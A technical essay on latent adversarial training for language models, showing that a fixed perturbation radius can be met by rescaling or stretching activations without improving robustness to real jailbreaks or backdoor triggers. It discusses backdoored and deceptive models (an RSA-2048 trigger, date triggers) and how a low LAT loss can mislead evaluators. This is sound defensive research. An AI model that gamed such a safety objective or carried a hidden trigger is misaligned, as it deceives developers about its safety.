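# Rescaled activations and the fixed perturbation radius in latent adversarial training

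## Latent adversarial training and what its radius is meant to guarantee

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a neural network to keep behaving well when an adversary disturbs its internal state. It derives from ordinary adversarial training, in which a search program looks for inputs that make the network fail and the network then trains on those inputs. In LAT, the program instead adds the most damaging vector it can find to the numbers the network computes partway through, and training adjusts the network to produce the right output anyway. The perturbation radius ε limits the vector's length so that the network can still learn to withstand it. Current work applies LAT mainly to large language models, often to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

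A low loss at the end of LAT seems to guarantee that no perturbation to the activations within distance ε makes the model misbehave. The strength of that guarantee depends on how large ε is relative to the activations, whose scale depends on the model's own parameters.

### The objective and the search

A network computes in layers and can be split into two parts after any of them. The early part f turns the input x into a vector of numbers, the activation h = f(x), and the later part g turns that vector into the output. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, carry one such vector for every token (a word or a fragment of one) in the text. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it. The vector is called the residual stream, and LAT on language models usually perturbs it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure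 Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, also tried perturbing the quantities inside the attention layers, but consistently got better results from the residual stream. For the language model Llama-2-7b-chat, they split the network at layer 4 of 32.

In a real model the vector has thousands of entries, but two are enough to follow the argument. Let h = (4, 3). Its length, or L2 norm, written ‖h‖, is √(4² + 3²) = 5. Suppose g multiplies the first entry by 0.8, subtracts 0.6 times the second, and refuses a request whenever the result is positive. Here the result is 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4, so the model refuses. An adversary with radius ε = 1 may add any vector δ of length 1 or less. Its best choice is (−0.8, 0.6), which moves the activation to (3.2, 3.6) and lowers the score to 0.4, so the model still refuses. With ε = 2 the best choice is (−1.6, 1.2), which lowers the score to −0.6, and the model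 complies. The refusal's margin is 1.4, because a perturbation must have length at least 1.4 to overturn it.

Casper and colleagues write the training objective as follows:

min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the target output for example i, the loss L measures how far the actual output is from yᵢ, and θ stands for the parameters of f and g together. The adversary picks the δᵢ that maximizes the loss, and training then changes θ to reduce that maximum. Training changes both f and g, but the radius stays at the value the experimenter set at the start.

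The formula adapts the min-max form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, where δ is added to the image. They also explained why the result can be read as a guarantee. If the loss is small for the worst perturbation in the allowed set, it is small for all of them, so no allowed attack fools the network. The guarantee therefore depends on which perturbations are allowed. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set to capture perceptual similarity, so that it would contain pictures a person could hardly tell from the original. This is sensible for pixels because their scale comes from the image format and is fixed before training, so a radius of a given size means the same thing for every network that takes the picture as input.

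Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from some δ and takes a step in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If δ is now longer than ε, PGD shrinks it back to length ε, then repeats the process. In the small example above with ε = 1, a first step might land on (−1.2, 0.9), which has length 1.5, and the projection would pull it back to (−0.8, 0.6). Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. Their evidence concerns small image classifiers, though, and a search that takes few or short steps may stop well inside the ball. A low training loss therefore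 means only that one particular search found nothing harmful within ε.

The adversary in the formula is untargeted, so any departure from the desired output, even gibberish, counts as a success. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a targeted adversary in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Each example in their jailbreak data has a harmful request, a completion that complies and a completion that refuses. The adversary looks for the δ that makes the compliant completion most likely, in effect minimising L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) for a bad output ỹ, and the model then learns to produce the refusal under that δ. Because the two completions differ, the adversary may perturb only the token positions of the prompt. They also attacked several layers at once (8, 16, 24 and 30 in the jailbreak runs), each with its own limit on the L2 norm of the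 perturbation. Unlike an untargeted adversary, a targeted one requires the developer to know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like.

Later variants have mostly changed how the adversary chooses its direction. Some skip the search and use the average difference between a model's activations on harmless and harmful prompts, since shifting activations along that difference tends to stop the model from refusing. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that both approaches keep producing the same sort of harmful answer. Their adversary uses no target text and jointly optimises a set of directions to cause large and mutually dissimilar shifts in a deeper layer. The treatment of perturbation size has changed much less. In Chen and colleagues' general formula for the whole family, the perturbation is a unit vector multiplied by a strength λ, which plays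 the role of ε.

### Why attack activations at all

Ordinary adversarial training repairs only the failures that someone can find, and some may be impossible to find by searching over inputs. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, discusses Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves well unless its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a large number set as a public challenge that nobody had factored. An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to write down the input that triggers the bad behavior. Yet someone may later publish the factors, and the deployed model would then encounter them. Hubinger points out that a date might work nearly as well as a trigger for a deceptive model, since text from after the training period is a good sign that training is over.

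Christiano's remedy was to make the adversary's task easier. In the version that Hubinger develops, the adversary only has to describe a situation with a "pseudo-input", such as "an input that contains the factors", and an overseeing process judges how the model would behave in it. Christiano had earlier listed a more direct option, letting the adversary control part of the model's internal computation, on the condition that the adversary should be able to produce any failure that could arise naturally but should not be so powerful that it can cause a failure trivially. This condition is one of the clearest statements in the alignment literature of what a perturbation limit is for.

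Adam Jermyn turned the option into a training scheme in 2022 and called it latent adversarial training. Vision researchers had been training on perturbed activations since at least 2018 to make models robust to ordinary image attacks, and Casper and colleagues cite both lines of work. Jermyn reasoned that a model with a hidden trigger probably contains something like a switch, a place in the middle of the network that registers whether the trigger has appeared. An adversary with access to the activations can flip the switch without factoring anything. The bad behaviour then appears during training, where the loss can penalise it.

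Jermyn's first worry was that the adversary would be too powerful. Suppose we want a language model that never prints the word "kill". An adversary that can freely rewrite the last layer can make any model print it, so we learn nothing about the model from its success. He suggested keeping the adversary out of the last few layers, letting it alter perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and bounding the size of each change. Casper and colleagues, and later Sheshadri and colleagues, bounded the size of the changes but not the number of activations changed, so the size bound, ε, is the main limit on the adversary.

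Jermyn expected people to notice badly set limits, because a network facing too strong an adversary keeps failing. That seems right for a radius that is too large. A radius that is too small is harder to notice, because the training loss falls as it would if the method had worked.

### From activations back to inputs

Casper and colleagues intend LAT to make models behave well on inputs the developers did not foresee, such as new jailbreaks or the trigger of a backdoor (a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains that trigger). Training a model to withstand changes to its activations is a means to that end. They say explicitly that LAT is not meant to defend against someone who can edit the activations directly. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) does consider such attackers, because anyone who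 downloads a model's weights can edit its activations.

The guarantee covers perturbed activations, so applying it to inputs takes a further argument. Let x be a training input with correct output y, and let x′ be an unforeseen input that calls for the same output, such as the same request with a backdoor trigger in it. (This ignores the complication that a trigger may add tokens.) The early part of the network maps x to f(x) and x′ to f(x′). If the vector f(x′) − f(x) is no longer than ε, it is one of the perturbations the adversary could have chosen when it attacked x. A small worst-case loss on x therefore implies a small loss on x′, even if nobody found x′. If the vector is longer than ε, the worst-case loss on x does not bound the loss on x′.

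This works only if the search came close to the true worst case and the activations that real failures produce lie inside the ball. Casper and colleagues note that many points in the ball correspond to no input. This doesn't matter much, and training on those points is the tradeoff for not having to search for inputs.

Whether the second condition holds depends on how ε compares with ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖, the distance a real trigger moves the activation. Nobody can measure that distance in advance for an unforeseen failure, and in practice researchers choose ε in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of values in each experiment and selected among them. Casper and colleagues list as a limitation of the method that the perturbation size is hard to interpret and hard to choose on principle. They also observe that pixels all have comparable ranges, whereas one neuron's activations may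 be distributed quite differently from another's, so the same ε can allow changes that are large relative to one neuron's usual range and small relative to another's.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses ε = 2.0 at four depths in each of three models (Ministral-8B, gemma-2-9b and OLMo-2-7B), with eight PGD steps. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) sets the limit at 6.0, with sixteen steps. The effect of a push depends on the length of the activations it is added to, so the second adversary is not necessarily three times as strong. A push of length 6 may have little effect in a network whose activations are hundreds of units long but do severe damage in one where they are about 5 units long, as in the small example above. Even within one model, a push of length 2.0 can have a different effect a fifth of the way through than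 it does near the end.

### The radius as a factor of safety

Advocates of LAT have borrowed the idea of a safety factor from engineering. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) compared attacks on activations and weights to building structures with a "factor of safety of five or something", so that they can bear five times the greatest load they should ever meet. Che and colleagues make the same comparison in print, arguing that safety-critical systems should be tested under stresses at least as extreme as those they will face in use. On this reading, ε is a safety margin. A model that stays harmless when an adversary perturbs its activations should also stay harmless under the milder disturbances that real prompts cause.

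The comparison is attractive partly because the factor's purpose is close to the aim of LAT. According to the encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, it must cover, among other things, loads higher than anyone foresaw and unknown ways of failing. But the same entry defines the factor as a ratio, the greatest load that does not cause failure divided by the load actually applied. In *Factors of safety*, Dr. Drang (2025) gives the example of a one-inch wire rope with a strength of 103,400 pounds holding up 20,000 pounds, which has a factor of about 5.2. Both quantities are in pounds, so the units cancel, and the factor is the same in newtons.

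A radius of 2.0 is a length in whatever units the activations have at that layer, not a ratio. To get something like a factor of safety, one would have to divide it by the distance that the inputs that matter move the activation in the same trained model. In the two-number example, the refusal withstands any push shorter than 1.4. If the worst real jailbreak moves the activation by 0.35, the factor is 4 and the refusal holds with a wide margin. If the jailbreak instead moves it by 2.8, the same 1.4 gives a factor of one half, and the model fails if the push is in the harmful direction.

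Latent adversarial training changes f, so it can also change the distance between the activations f(x) and f(x′). Suppose a network multiplies all its activations by ten and its later layers divide them by ten again. The network's outputs stay the same, but the distance between f(x) and f(x′) becomes ten times larger. If ε stays fixed, the adversary's largest perturbation is then a tenth as large relative to that distance. Because training can change this ratio, it is unclear what withstanding every perturbation of length ε shows about a model's robustness to real inputs.

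## What a fixed radius measures when the model sets the scale

The tenfold rescaling just described doesn't change a network's outputs, but it lowers the network's loss under latent attack. A large enough factor brings that loss as close as we like to the loss without an attack. The proof is short, but it relies on three premises that real networks only partly satisfy.

### The rescaling

Take a network with early part f and later part g, and choose some c greater than 1. Build a second network whose early part is c·f(x) and whose later part is g(h/c). With no perturbation, the second network outputs

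g(c·f(x)/c) = g(f(x)),

which is the first network's output for every x. If the adversary adds δ to the second network's activation, the output is

g((c·f(x) + δ)/c) = g(f(x) + δ/c).

Adding δ to the second network therefore has the same effect as adding δ/c to the first. Since δ can be any vector of length at most ε, δ/c can be any vector of length at most ε/c. An adversary with radius ε in the second network can thus do exactly what an adversary with radius ε/c can do in the first. We call ε/c the effective radius. It is the limit in the original model's units. If ε is 2 and training has made the activations ten times longer, the effective radius is 0.2.

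Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove the same identity for linear models. Dividing the inputs by η and multiplying the coefficients by η leaves every prediction unchanged, but affects the worst-case error as if the disturbance were η times larger. They show that this can change a scientific conclusion. In one of their settings, a model with more input features has smaller coefficients and so looks more robust to a disturbance of fixed L2 length. Dividing the inputs by the square root of the number of features keeps the length of a typical input constant as features are added, and the size of the coefficients then levels off instead of falling to zero. Researchers working on word embeddings pointed out a version of the problem in 2016.

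If g and the loss function are continuous, the LAT loss (the average worst-case loss over the training examples) approaches the clean loss (the loss with no perturbation) as c grows. It can never fall below the clean loss, because the adversary can choose δ = 0. Around each training activation, there is some distance within which the loss rises by less than, say, 0.01. The training set is finite, so these distances have a smallest value, r. Once c exceeds ε/r, the adversary can't go beyond that distance on any example, so the LAT loss is within 0.01 of the clean loss. The same argument works for any positive tolerance. If the loss rises by at most K per unit of distance, the gap is at most Kε/c, so each tenfold inflation of the activations divides this bound by ten.

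A model with a backdoor that behaves perfectly on every training example has a clean loss close to zero. LAT is supposed to expose the backdoor by producing a high loss under perturbation, but a rescaled version of the model with the same backdoor has a LAT loss that is also close to zero. For every function the architecture can compute, a suitable c brings the LAT loss as near to the clean loss as we like. Under the premises, the LAT objective therefore rules out no input-output function that ordinary training on the same data would accept.

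The objective also has no best solution in general, because doubling c never hurts and usually helps a little. Shekhovtsov and Flach (2018), in *Stochastic Normalizations as Bayesian Learning*, describe the reverse problem. When a layer normalises its output, the length of its weight vector doesn't affect the output. Shortening the weights therefore always reduces a penalty on their length, and the combined problem has no minimiser.

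### The premises

The model class must allow the rescaling, so that if training can reach f and g, it can also reach c·f(x) and g(h/c). This holds when f ends with a trainable linear map and g begins with another, because the weights and biases of the first map can be multiplied by c and the weights of the second divided by c. A rectifier between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero, makes no difference, because rectifying cz gives c times the result of rectifying z. Transformers are more complicated, since many layers write to and read from the same residual stream and normalise what they read.

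*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this property of rectifiers to challenge the proposal that a trained network generalises well when its loss stays low throughout a ball of fixed radius around its weights. Dinh and colleagues scaled one layer down and the next layer up until the norm of the first layer's weights was at most the radius. The ball then contained a network with that layer set to zero, which gives the same output for every input and so has a high loss. The rescaled network still computed its original function but now counted as fragile by this measure, whereas in LAT the same kind of rescaling can make a fragile network look robust.

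The proof also needs g to be continuous, but only at the training activations, where a jump would keep the worst-case loss high at every effective radius. The layers of a standard network are continuous, so they meet this requirement.

Finally, training must not otherwise penalise scale. LAT recipes usually add terms that preserve the model's ordinary abilities, but these need not constrain the size of the activations. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses four terms, which reward safe answers on clean inputs, make a leak less likely under the worst perturbation, preserve good answers to benign prompts, and penalise departures from the frozen base model's output probabilities. The rescaling makes the perturbation term easier to satisfy. It leaves the other three unchanged because it changes none of the clean outputs. This includes the term that ties the model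 to its base version, which compares outputs and not activations.

Casper and colleagues also clip each perturbed activation to the range of the unperturbed activations in the same batch. This keeps the attack out of irrelevant parts of activation space, but the range grows by the same factor c as the activations. In the original units, the clipping limits therefore stay the same while the perturbation ball inside them shrinks.

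Weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, limits the benefit of rescaling. If f's last map has squared weight norm P and g's first map has squared weight norm Q, their total after rescaling is c²P + Q/c², which eventually rises with c. The best c under weight decay is therefore finite. It may still be greater than 1, and how far training moves towards it is an empirical question.

### A one-dimensional example

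Let f(x) = ax and g(h) = bh, and suppose the training data fix the product ab at 4, so the output is 4x for any a. Take ε = 0.5 and x = 1, where the clean output is 4. The adversary's best attack lowers the activation from a to a − 0.5, which changes the output to b(a − 0.5) = 4(1 − 0.5/a).

| a | b | Worst-case output at x = 1 | Push on the activation that brings the output to zero | Change in x that brings the output to zero |
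|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 3.98 | 100 | 1 |

All three networks compute 4x, and in each of them an input change of just over 1 flips the sign of the output. Yet the last network seems almost immune to attack when judged by its worst-case output, and a hundred times more robust than the first when judged by the perturbation it withstands. To widen the input margin, training would have to change the function. An output of 4x + 4, for instance, changes sign at x = −1 instead of x = 0, which doubles the distance from x = 1.

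A result from Ribeiro and Schön helps explain why training on a fixed ball works better in some places than in others. For a linear predictor under an L2 attack, the worst squared error is (|e| + ε‖β‖)², where e is the error without an attack and β is the vector of coefficients. Adversarial training therefore discourages large coefficients, and they show that it resembles ridge regression and the lasso, two standard methods for shrinking them. When the inputs are data, shrinking the coefficients changes the predictions, so the predictor loses some accuracy as it gains robustness.

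In the example, the later part g is a linear predictor with a single coefficient b, and its input is the activation, which f controls. If the target at x = 1 is 4, the clean error is zero in every row and the worst squared error is (0.5b)², or 4, 0.04 and 0.0004. Shrinking b doesn't raise the clean error, because a grows to compensate, so the tradeoff that makes adversarial training informative on pixels disappears.

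### What happens to real inputs

A jailbroken version x′ of a training request x passes through f before it reaches g, so in the rescaled network the jailbreak moves the activation by

c·f(x′) − c·f(x) = c·(f(x′) − f(x)).

The displacement grows by the same factor c as the activations, and g then divides it by c, so the jailbreak works exactly as well as before.

In the two-number network, a push of length 1.4 in the worst direction was enough to overturn the refusal, so the adversary succeeded at ε = 2. If the network multiplies its activations by ten and g divides them by ten, the margin becomes 14. A push of length 2 then lowers the refusal score only from 1.4 to 1.2, and the model passes. But a jailbreak that used to move the activation by 2.8 in the harmful direction now moves it by 28, so the score still falls to −1.4 and the model complies. The margin is half the jailbreak's displacement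 in both networks.

After rescaling, the LAT guarantee that no perturbation of length ε causes a failure still holds, but it covers only the unforeseen inputs that originally moved the activation by ε/c or less. The training loss goes down while the guarantee covers fewer inputs.

LAT can still work in practice. Casper and colleagues tested their models on held-out attacks and planted triggers, which enter through f, so a change of units makes them neither stronger nor weaker. LAT usually improved the results, so training must have changed the functions those models compute. The improvement is good evidence of robustness because it was measured on real inputs, and a low LAT loss could not have provided that evidence.

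Che and colleagues consider an attacker who edits the activations directly. Inflation would not stop this attacker, who can also measure the activations and choose a perturbation c times longer. If the attacker uses the average difference between two sets of activations in the inflated model, that vector is already c times longer. Inflation would, however, weaken a perturbation computed on the original model and reused without adjustment.

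The proof also affects how to read experiments that vary the radius. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes a radius chosen on Qwen3-8B and reused unchanged on other model families. In its sensitivity test, a larger radius always lowered the success rate of attacks, but the gains became small beyond ε = 1. The paper concludes that the method is not sensitive to the exact value within the useful range. That may well be right, since the test measures the success of attacks, not the LAT loss. But the gains may level off either because the ball already contains the perturbations that matter, or because training with a larger radius enlarges the network's activations, so that the effective radius hardly grows. Measuring the activations after training at each ε would help distinguish these explanations.

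The same paper finds that attacks on layers 8 to 16 give the largest reductions, and suggests that the relevant abstractions are at intermediate depth. If it used one absolute radius for every layer, that comparison confounds a layer's depth with the scale of its activations. Casper and colleagues avoided this in their sweep over layers by setting the bound to a fixed proportion of the activation norm in each batch.

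### Stretching a single direction

Multiplying by c is a special case. Let A be any invertible matrix, and replace f(x) by A·f(x) and g(h) by g(A⁻¹h). The clean outputs are again identical, and the perturbed output is g(f(x) + A⁻¹δ). In the original units, the adversary's possible perturbations are the vectors A⁻¹δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, which fill an ellipsoid with half-widths ε/σ₁, ε/σ₂ and so on. The σ's are the singular values of A, the factors by which A stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. If A is a rotation, every σ is 1 and the ellipsoid is the original ball. When A instead stretches one direction v by ten and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged, the ball becomes a tenth as thick along v and keeps its width in the perpendicular directions.

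Engineers make changes of this kind to real language models to prepare them for quantisation, which stores numbers in only a few bits by rounding them to a coarse grid. Quantisation works badly when a few activations are much larger than the rest, so *SmoothQuant* (2022) divides each activation channel by its own factor and multiplies the weights that read the channel by the same factor. The factors can shift the difficulty of quantisation towards the weights or the activations, and an even split works well for most of the models the paper covers, including the OPT and BLOOM families. In *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, Jokar (2026) surveys 43 methods that insert an invertible map and its inverse without changing a layer's output. He notes that the surrounding weights can absorb a map of the residual stream, with no extra computation at run time, if the map is a rotation or scales each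 channel separately. Rotations preserve L2 distances, so only the channel scalings affect an L2 radius. The size of individual channels in a working language model is therefore partly a matter of convention.

A stretch along one direction is also hard to notice. Suppose an activation has length 100 and its component along v is 1. Stretching it tenfold along v raises that component to 10 and the length to √(100² − 1² + 10²), or about 100.5. Activation lengths compared before and after training would therefore differ by half a percent, although the effective radius along v has fallen to a tenth of ε. If perturbations do harm only along v, this stretch protects the training loss as well as multiplying every activation by ten, which would raise the length to 1,000.

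The stretch becomes visible in the norm once it covers many directions. If the activation has a component of 1 along each of ten harmful directions, stretching all ten brings its length to about 104.8. With a hundred such directions, the length reaches about 141. How well a norm check works therefore depends on how many directions the attack can use and how large the activations already are along them.

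Some LAT runs train only low-rank adapters, which makes it easier to learn to stretch selected directions of the activation than to scale all of it uniformly. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction to it of rank at most 64, where the rank is the number of independent directions that the correction can affect. Multiplying a full-rank matrix by c needs a full-rank correction, which such an adapter can't represent. Stretching one direction v, of length 1, by c needs only the rank-one corrections (c − 1)vvᵀW to the matrix that writes the activation and (1/c − 1)Wvvᵀ to each matrix that reads it. An adapter of rank 64 can therefore stretch dozens of directions, provided that training adapts every matrix that writes to or reads from them.

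A selective stretch does as little for robustness to real inputs as a uniform one. A jailbreak that moved the activation by 3 along v before the stretch now moves it by 30, and g divides that shift by ten, back to 3.

### When the noise really has a fixed size

Inflating the activations gives no real protection against the disturbances considered so far, because they pass through f and grow with the activations. But in analogue hardware, which computes with currents or light instead of digital bits, physical noise enters after a layer has produced its result, and its size need not depend on that result. When it doesn't, a network that enlarges its activations before the noise enters and shrinks them afterwards is more reliable.

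In the one-dimensional example, suppose a circuit adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the activation ax. The resulting output error has a standard deviation of 0.5b, which is 2 when a = 1 and 0.02 when a = 100. At x = 1, the ratio of signal power to noise power is (a/0.5)², so it rises from 4 to 40,000. A radio transmitter overcomes static in the same way, by sending a stronger signal. Engineers specify a noisy channel's capacity at a given transmission power because unlimited power could overcome any fixed amount of noise. But a stronger signal doesn't correct a mistake that was already in the message, and a jailbreak is like such a mistake.

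*Walking Noise* (Borras, Klein and Fröning, 2022) observed this kind of inflation in small image and speech classifiers. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the activations at one layer at a time, during both training and use, and measured how much noise halved the network's accuracy above chance. Networks trained with the noise withstood much more of it. To find out why, the researchers trained some networks with all weights confined between −1 and 1. In one image classifier with batch normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard range, the unconfined weights grew to between 13 and 51 times the average size of the confined ones, depending on the layer. The networks with larger weights were also more robust. Without batch normalisation, the confined and unconfined networks had weights of similar size and were similarly robust.

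Batch normalisation supplies the division by c, so the network doesn't have to learn it. A layer can produce very large activations, and after the noise is added, the normalisation shrinks signal and noise together. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find the rescaling used in the proof when training with fixed additive noise favours it. It doesn't settle how LAT behaves, because random noise is weaker than perturbations from an adversary searching for the worst case, and these classifiers are far smaller than language models.

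Whether that solution is desirable depends on why the noise is there. Shekhovtsov and Flach discuss noise that researchers add during training to make networks generalise better. A network can suppress fixed noise completely by scaling one layer by γ and the next by 1/γ, which defeats the purpose, so they recommend adding the noise after a normalisation layer, where the average signal-to-noise ratio stays fixed. Borras and colleagues welcome the same rescaling because their noise represents a physical disturbance that will remain the same size when the network is in use. In LAT, the perturbation stands in for the effects of unforeseen inputs, so it is closer to the noise Shekhovtsov and Flach discuss.

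Quantisation error usually grows with the activations, so it doesn't act as fixed noise. As Jokar explains, a low-bit format typically gives a whole group of values one shared scale, set by the largest value in the group. Suppose the grid has seven steps on each side of zero and the largest activation is 70. The steps are then 10 apart, and rounding can shift a value by up to 5. If every activation is multiplied by ten, the steps are 100 apart and rounding can shift a value by up to 50, so the relative error is the same. Inflation helps only if the grid spacing is fixed in advance and the enlarged values still fit on the grid. Enlarging a single channel can do damage, because one very large value forces all the others in its group onto a coarser grid.

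When noise grows with the activation, a network gains nothing by inflating its activations, though it may find another way to resist the noise. Borras and colleagues also multiplied activations by random factors and expected the weights not to grow, because larger weights would leave the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. Some layers nevertheless tolerated noise with a standard deviation of up to 10¹⁰, with accuracy falling by no more than ten percentage points. The activations had split into two groups, one near zero and one very large, and multiplying by a random factor rarely moves a value from one group to the other. This makes the network robust to multiplicative noise, but nothing suggests that the robustness would carry over to unusual inputs.

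### What has to stay fixed

For a radius to mean the same thing throughout training, the set of allowed perturbations has to change with the activations. If training turns each activation h into Ah, every allowed perturbation δ should become Aδ. The adversary can then do to the new network what it could do to the old one, so the network can't become more robust just by changing coordinates. A fixed ball meets this condition only when A is a rotation or a reflection.

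A bound proportional to the activation's length also meets it when A multiplies everything by the same factor. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this type of bound for weight perturbations. It lets each layer's weights change by up to a tenth of their norm, so that rescaling a layer doesn't affect the measurement and layers can be compared with each other. For activations, a proportional bound still does not prevent the selective stretch. In the example with length 100, the bound would grow by half a percent while the activation's component along v grew tenfold.

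The most direct solution is to freeze f. The activations then keep their original scale, so ε means the same thing throughout training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) freezes the original network and trains only a small edit to the activations at one layer. If that layer comes after the attacked one, training can't change the scale on which the adversary acts. The paper's ordinary LAT baseline trains every parameter, so that scale can change. Freezing f doesn't stop the later layers from becoming unresponsive to the directions under attack. It also rules out any improvement LAT might have made in the early layers.

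Developers can instead let f change but limit how strongly it amplifies its input. PixelDP, from *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), does this for image classifiers. It adds random noise inside the network and uses it to derive a guaranteed radius, measured in pixels, within which no change to the image alters the prediction. The radius depends on the sensitivity Δ of the layers before the noise, which is the largest distance their output can move per unit of change in the image. The paper warns that training will otherwise scale up Δ and void the guarantee, so PixelDP holds Δ constant, either by normalising the weights of these layers or by projecting them back to a sensitivity of 1 after every training step.

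The same quantity converts a latent radius into an input radius. If f moves its output by at most Δ per unit of input change, every input within ε/Δ of x has an activation within ε of f(x), so a guarantee over the latent ball covers all of those inputs. In the one-dimensional example, Δ equals a. With ε = 0.5, the guarantee covers input changes of up to 0.5 when a = 1, 0.05 when a = 10 and 0.005 when a = 100. The worst-case output improves from 2 to 3.98 as a rises from 1 to 100. Reporting ε/Δ beside the loss would show that this improvement came from covering a hundredth of the original input distance.

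This is harder to do for language models. PixelDP usually places its noise early in the network, because known bounds on sensitivity become looser with every layer they cover, whereas LAT often attacks layers well inside a transformer. Prompts also lack a natural unit of distance comparable to a change in pixel values. A developer can instead measure how far particular inputs, such as known jailbreaks and their harmless counterparts, move the trained model's activations. Those displacements grow with any inflation of the activations, including a stretch along a single direction that the displacements share.

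## How a transformer can enlarge its activations without changing its outputs

The proof in the previous section multiplies the activations by c in the early part of the network and divides them by c in the later part. A transformer hardly needs the division, because most of its layers already divide their input by its own size. The multiplication is harder, because many layers add their outputs to the same residual stream and all of those outputs have to be multiplied by c. Most LAT recipes also freeze some of the parameters that would have to change.

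### Layers that ignore length

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In the common "pre-norm" design, each of them reads the residual stream through a normalisation layer, usually RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢhᵢ / √(m + η)

Here m is the mean of the squared entries of h, the γ's are learned gains, and η is a constant, often around a millionth, that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, which older models such as GPT-2 use, also subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing and adds a learned bias at the end. In both cases, multiplying h by c multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by c, so the result stays the same apart from the tiny effect of η.

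The layer then adds its output F to the stream, so that h becomes h + F(RMSNorm(h)). Suppose the embeddings (the vectors that start the stream) grow by c, and so does everything the layers write. The stream is then c times longer at every depth, but each layer still reads the same normalised vector. One more normalisation comes before the final readout, so the outputs don't change either. Training can achieve this by multiplying the embeddings and the last matrix of each layer, with its bias if it has one, by c. No matrix that reads the stream has to change. (Some models use one table both to embed tokens and to read out the answer. They must also divide the last set of gains by c.)

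In the earlier example with activation (4, 3), the later part now computes its refusal score from the normalised vector, with all gains equal to 1. The score is 0.8 times the first entry minus 0.6 times the second. The root-mean-square size of (4, 3) is √12.5, or 3.54, so the normalised vector is (1.13, 0.85) and the score is 0.40. Scaling the activation to (40, 30) increases the size to 35.4 but leaves the normalised vector and the score unchanged. The adversary then adds its best perturbation of length 2, (−1.6, 1.2). This changes (4, 3) to (2.4, 4.2), which lowers the score to −0.18, and the model complies. The same perturbation changes (40, 30) to (38.4, 31.2), which lowers the score only to 0.34, and the model refuses.

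As in the general proof, the perturbation has the same effect on every later layer as one of length ε/c in the original model.

### When only the early layers grow

The adversary perturbs the residual stream at one layer, so the training loss falls as soon as earlier layers increase the stream's norm there. But this changes the model's outputs if the later layers stay the same.

Suppose the stream holds (4, 3) at the attacked layer and the next layer adds (−3, 1), which gives (1, 4). If the earlier layers inflate the stream tenfold, the next layer receives the same normalised vector and still adds (−3, 1). The sum is now (37, 31), which is only about three degrees from the direction of (4, 3), so the layer has almost no effect on the direction. To restore the original result's direction, the layer has to add (−30, 10), giving (10, 40). Every later layer must also scale up its output tenfold.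 None of them can simply shrink the stream back to its old length, because a layer can only add to the stream.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) measured the effect of changing activation length at one layer only. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a running model's activations to change its behaviour. The experiments steered seven models three quarters of the way through their layers, then scaled the steered activation without changing its direction. Raising the scale factor from 1.0 to 1.2 changed the steered behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points, but under strong steering it improved perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. The paper suggests that a longer vector leaves more room for other information. Another possible reason is that later writes became a sixth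 smaller relative to the stream. Either way, length at a single layer affects the output, so the loss terms that protect a model's ordinary abilities should resist growth confined to the early layers.

The same paper trained linear classifiers to detect concepts such as sentiment and toxicity from activations. The classifiers worked almost as well when the activations were scaled to length 1, while classifiers that received only the length did little better than chance. This is expected if the layers discard the length of their inputs.

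Some models normalise each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. OLMo 2, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), applies RMSNorm after each attention and feed-forward layer instead of before it. Multiplying the layer's last matrix by c then has no effect, because the gains of the output normalisation set the size of what the layer adds. To make the stream c times larger, training has to multiply those gains and the embeddings by c. Each layer's input is then also c times larger. This doesn't affect attention, because OLMo 2 also normalises the queries and keys, and the output normalisation cancels the remaining factor of c. But the feed-forward layer contains a gate, which is a nonlinear function of its input, so training must also divide the gate's matrix by c. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise both before and after each layer, so they need larger output gains and embeddings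 but no smaller gate matrix.

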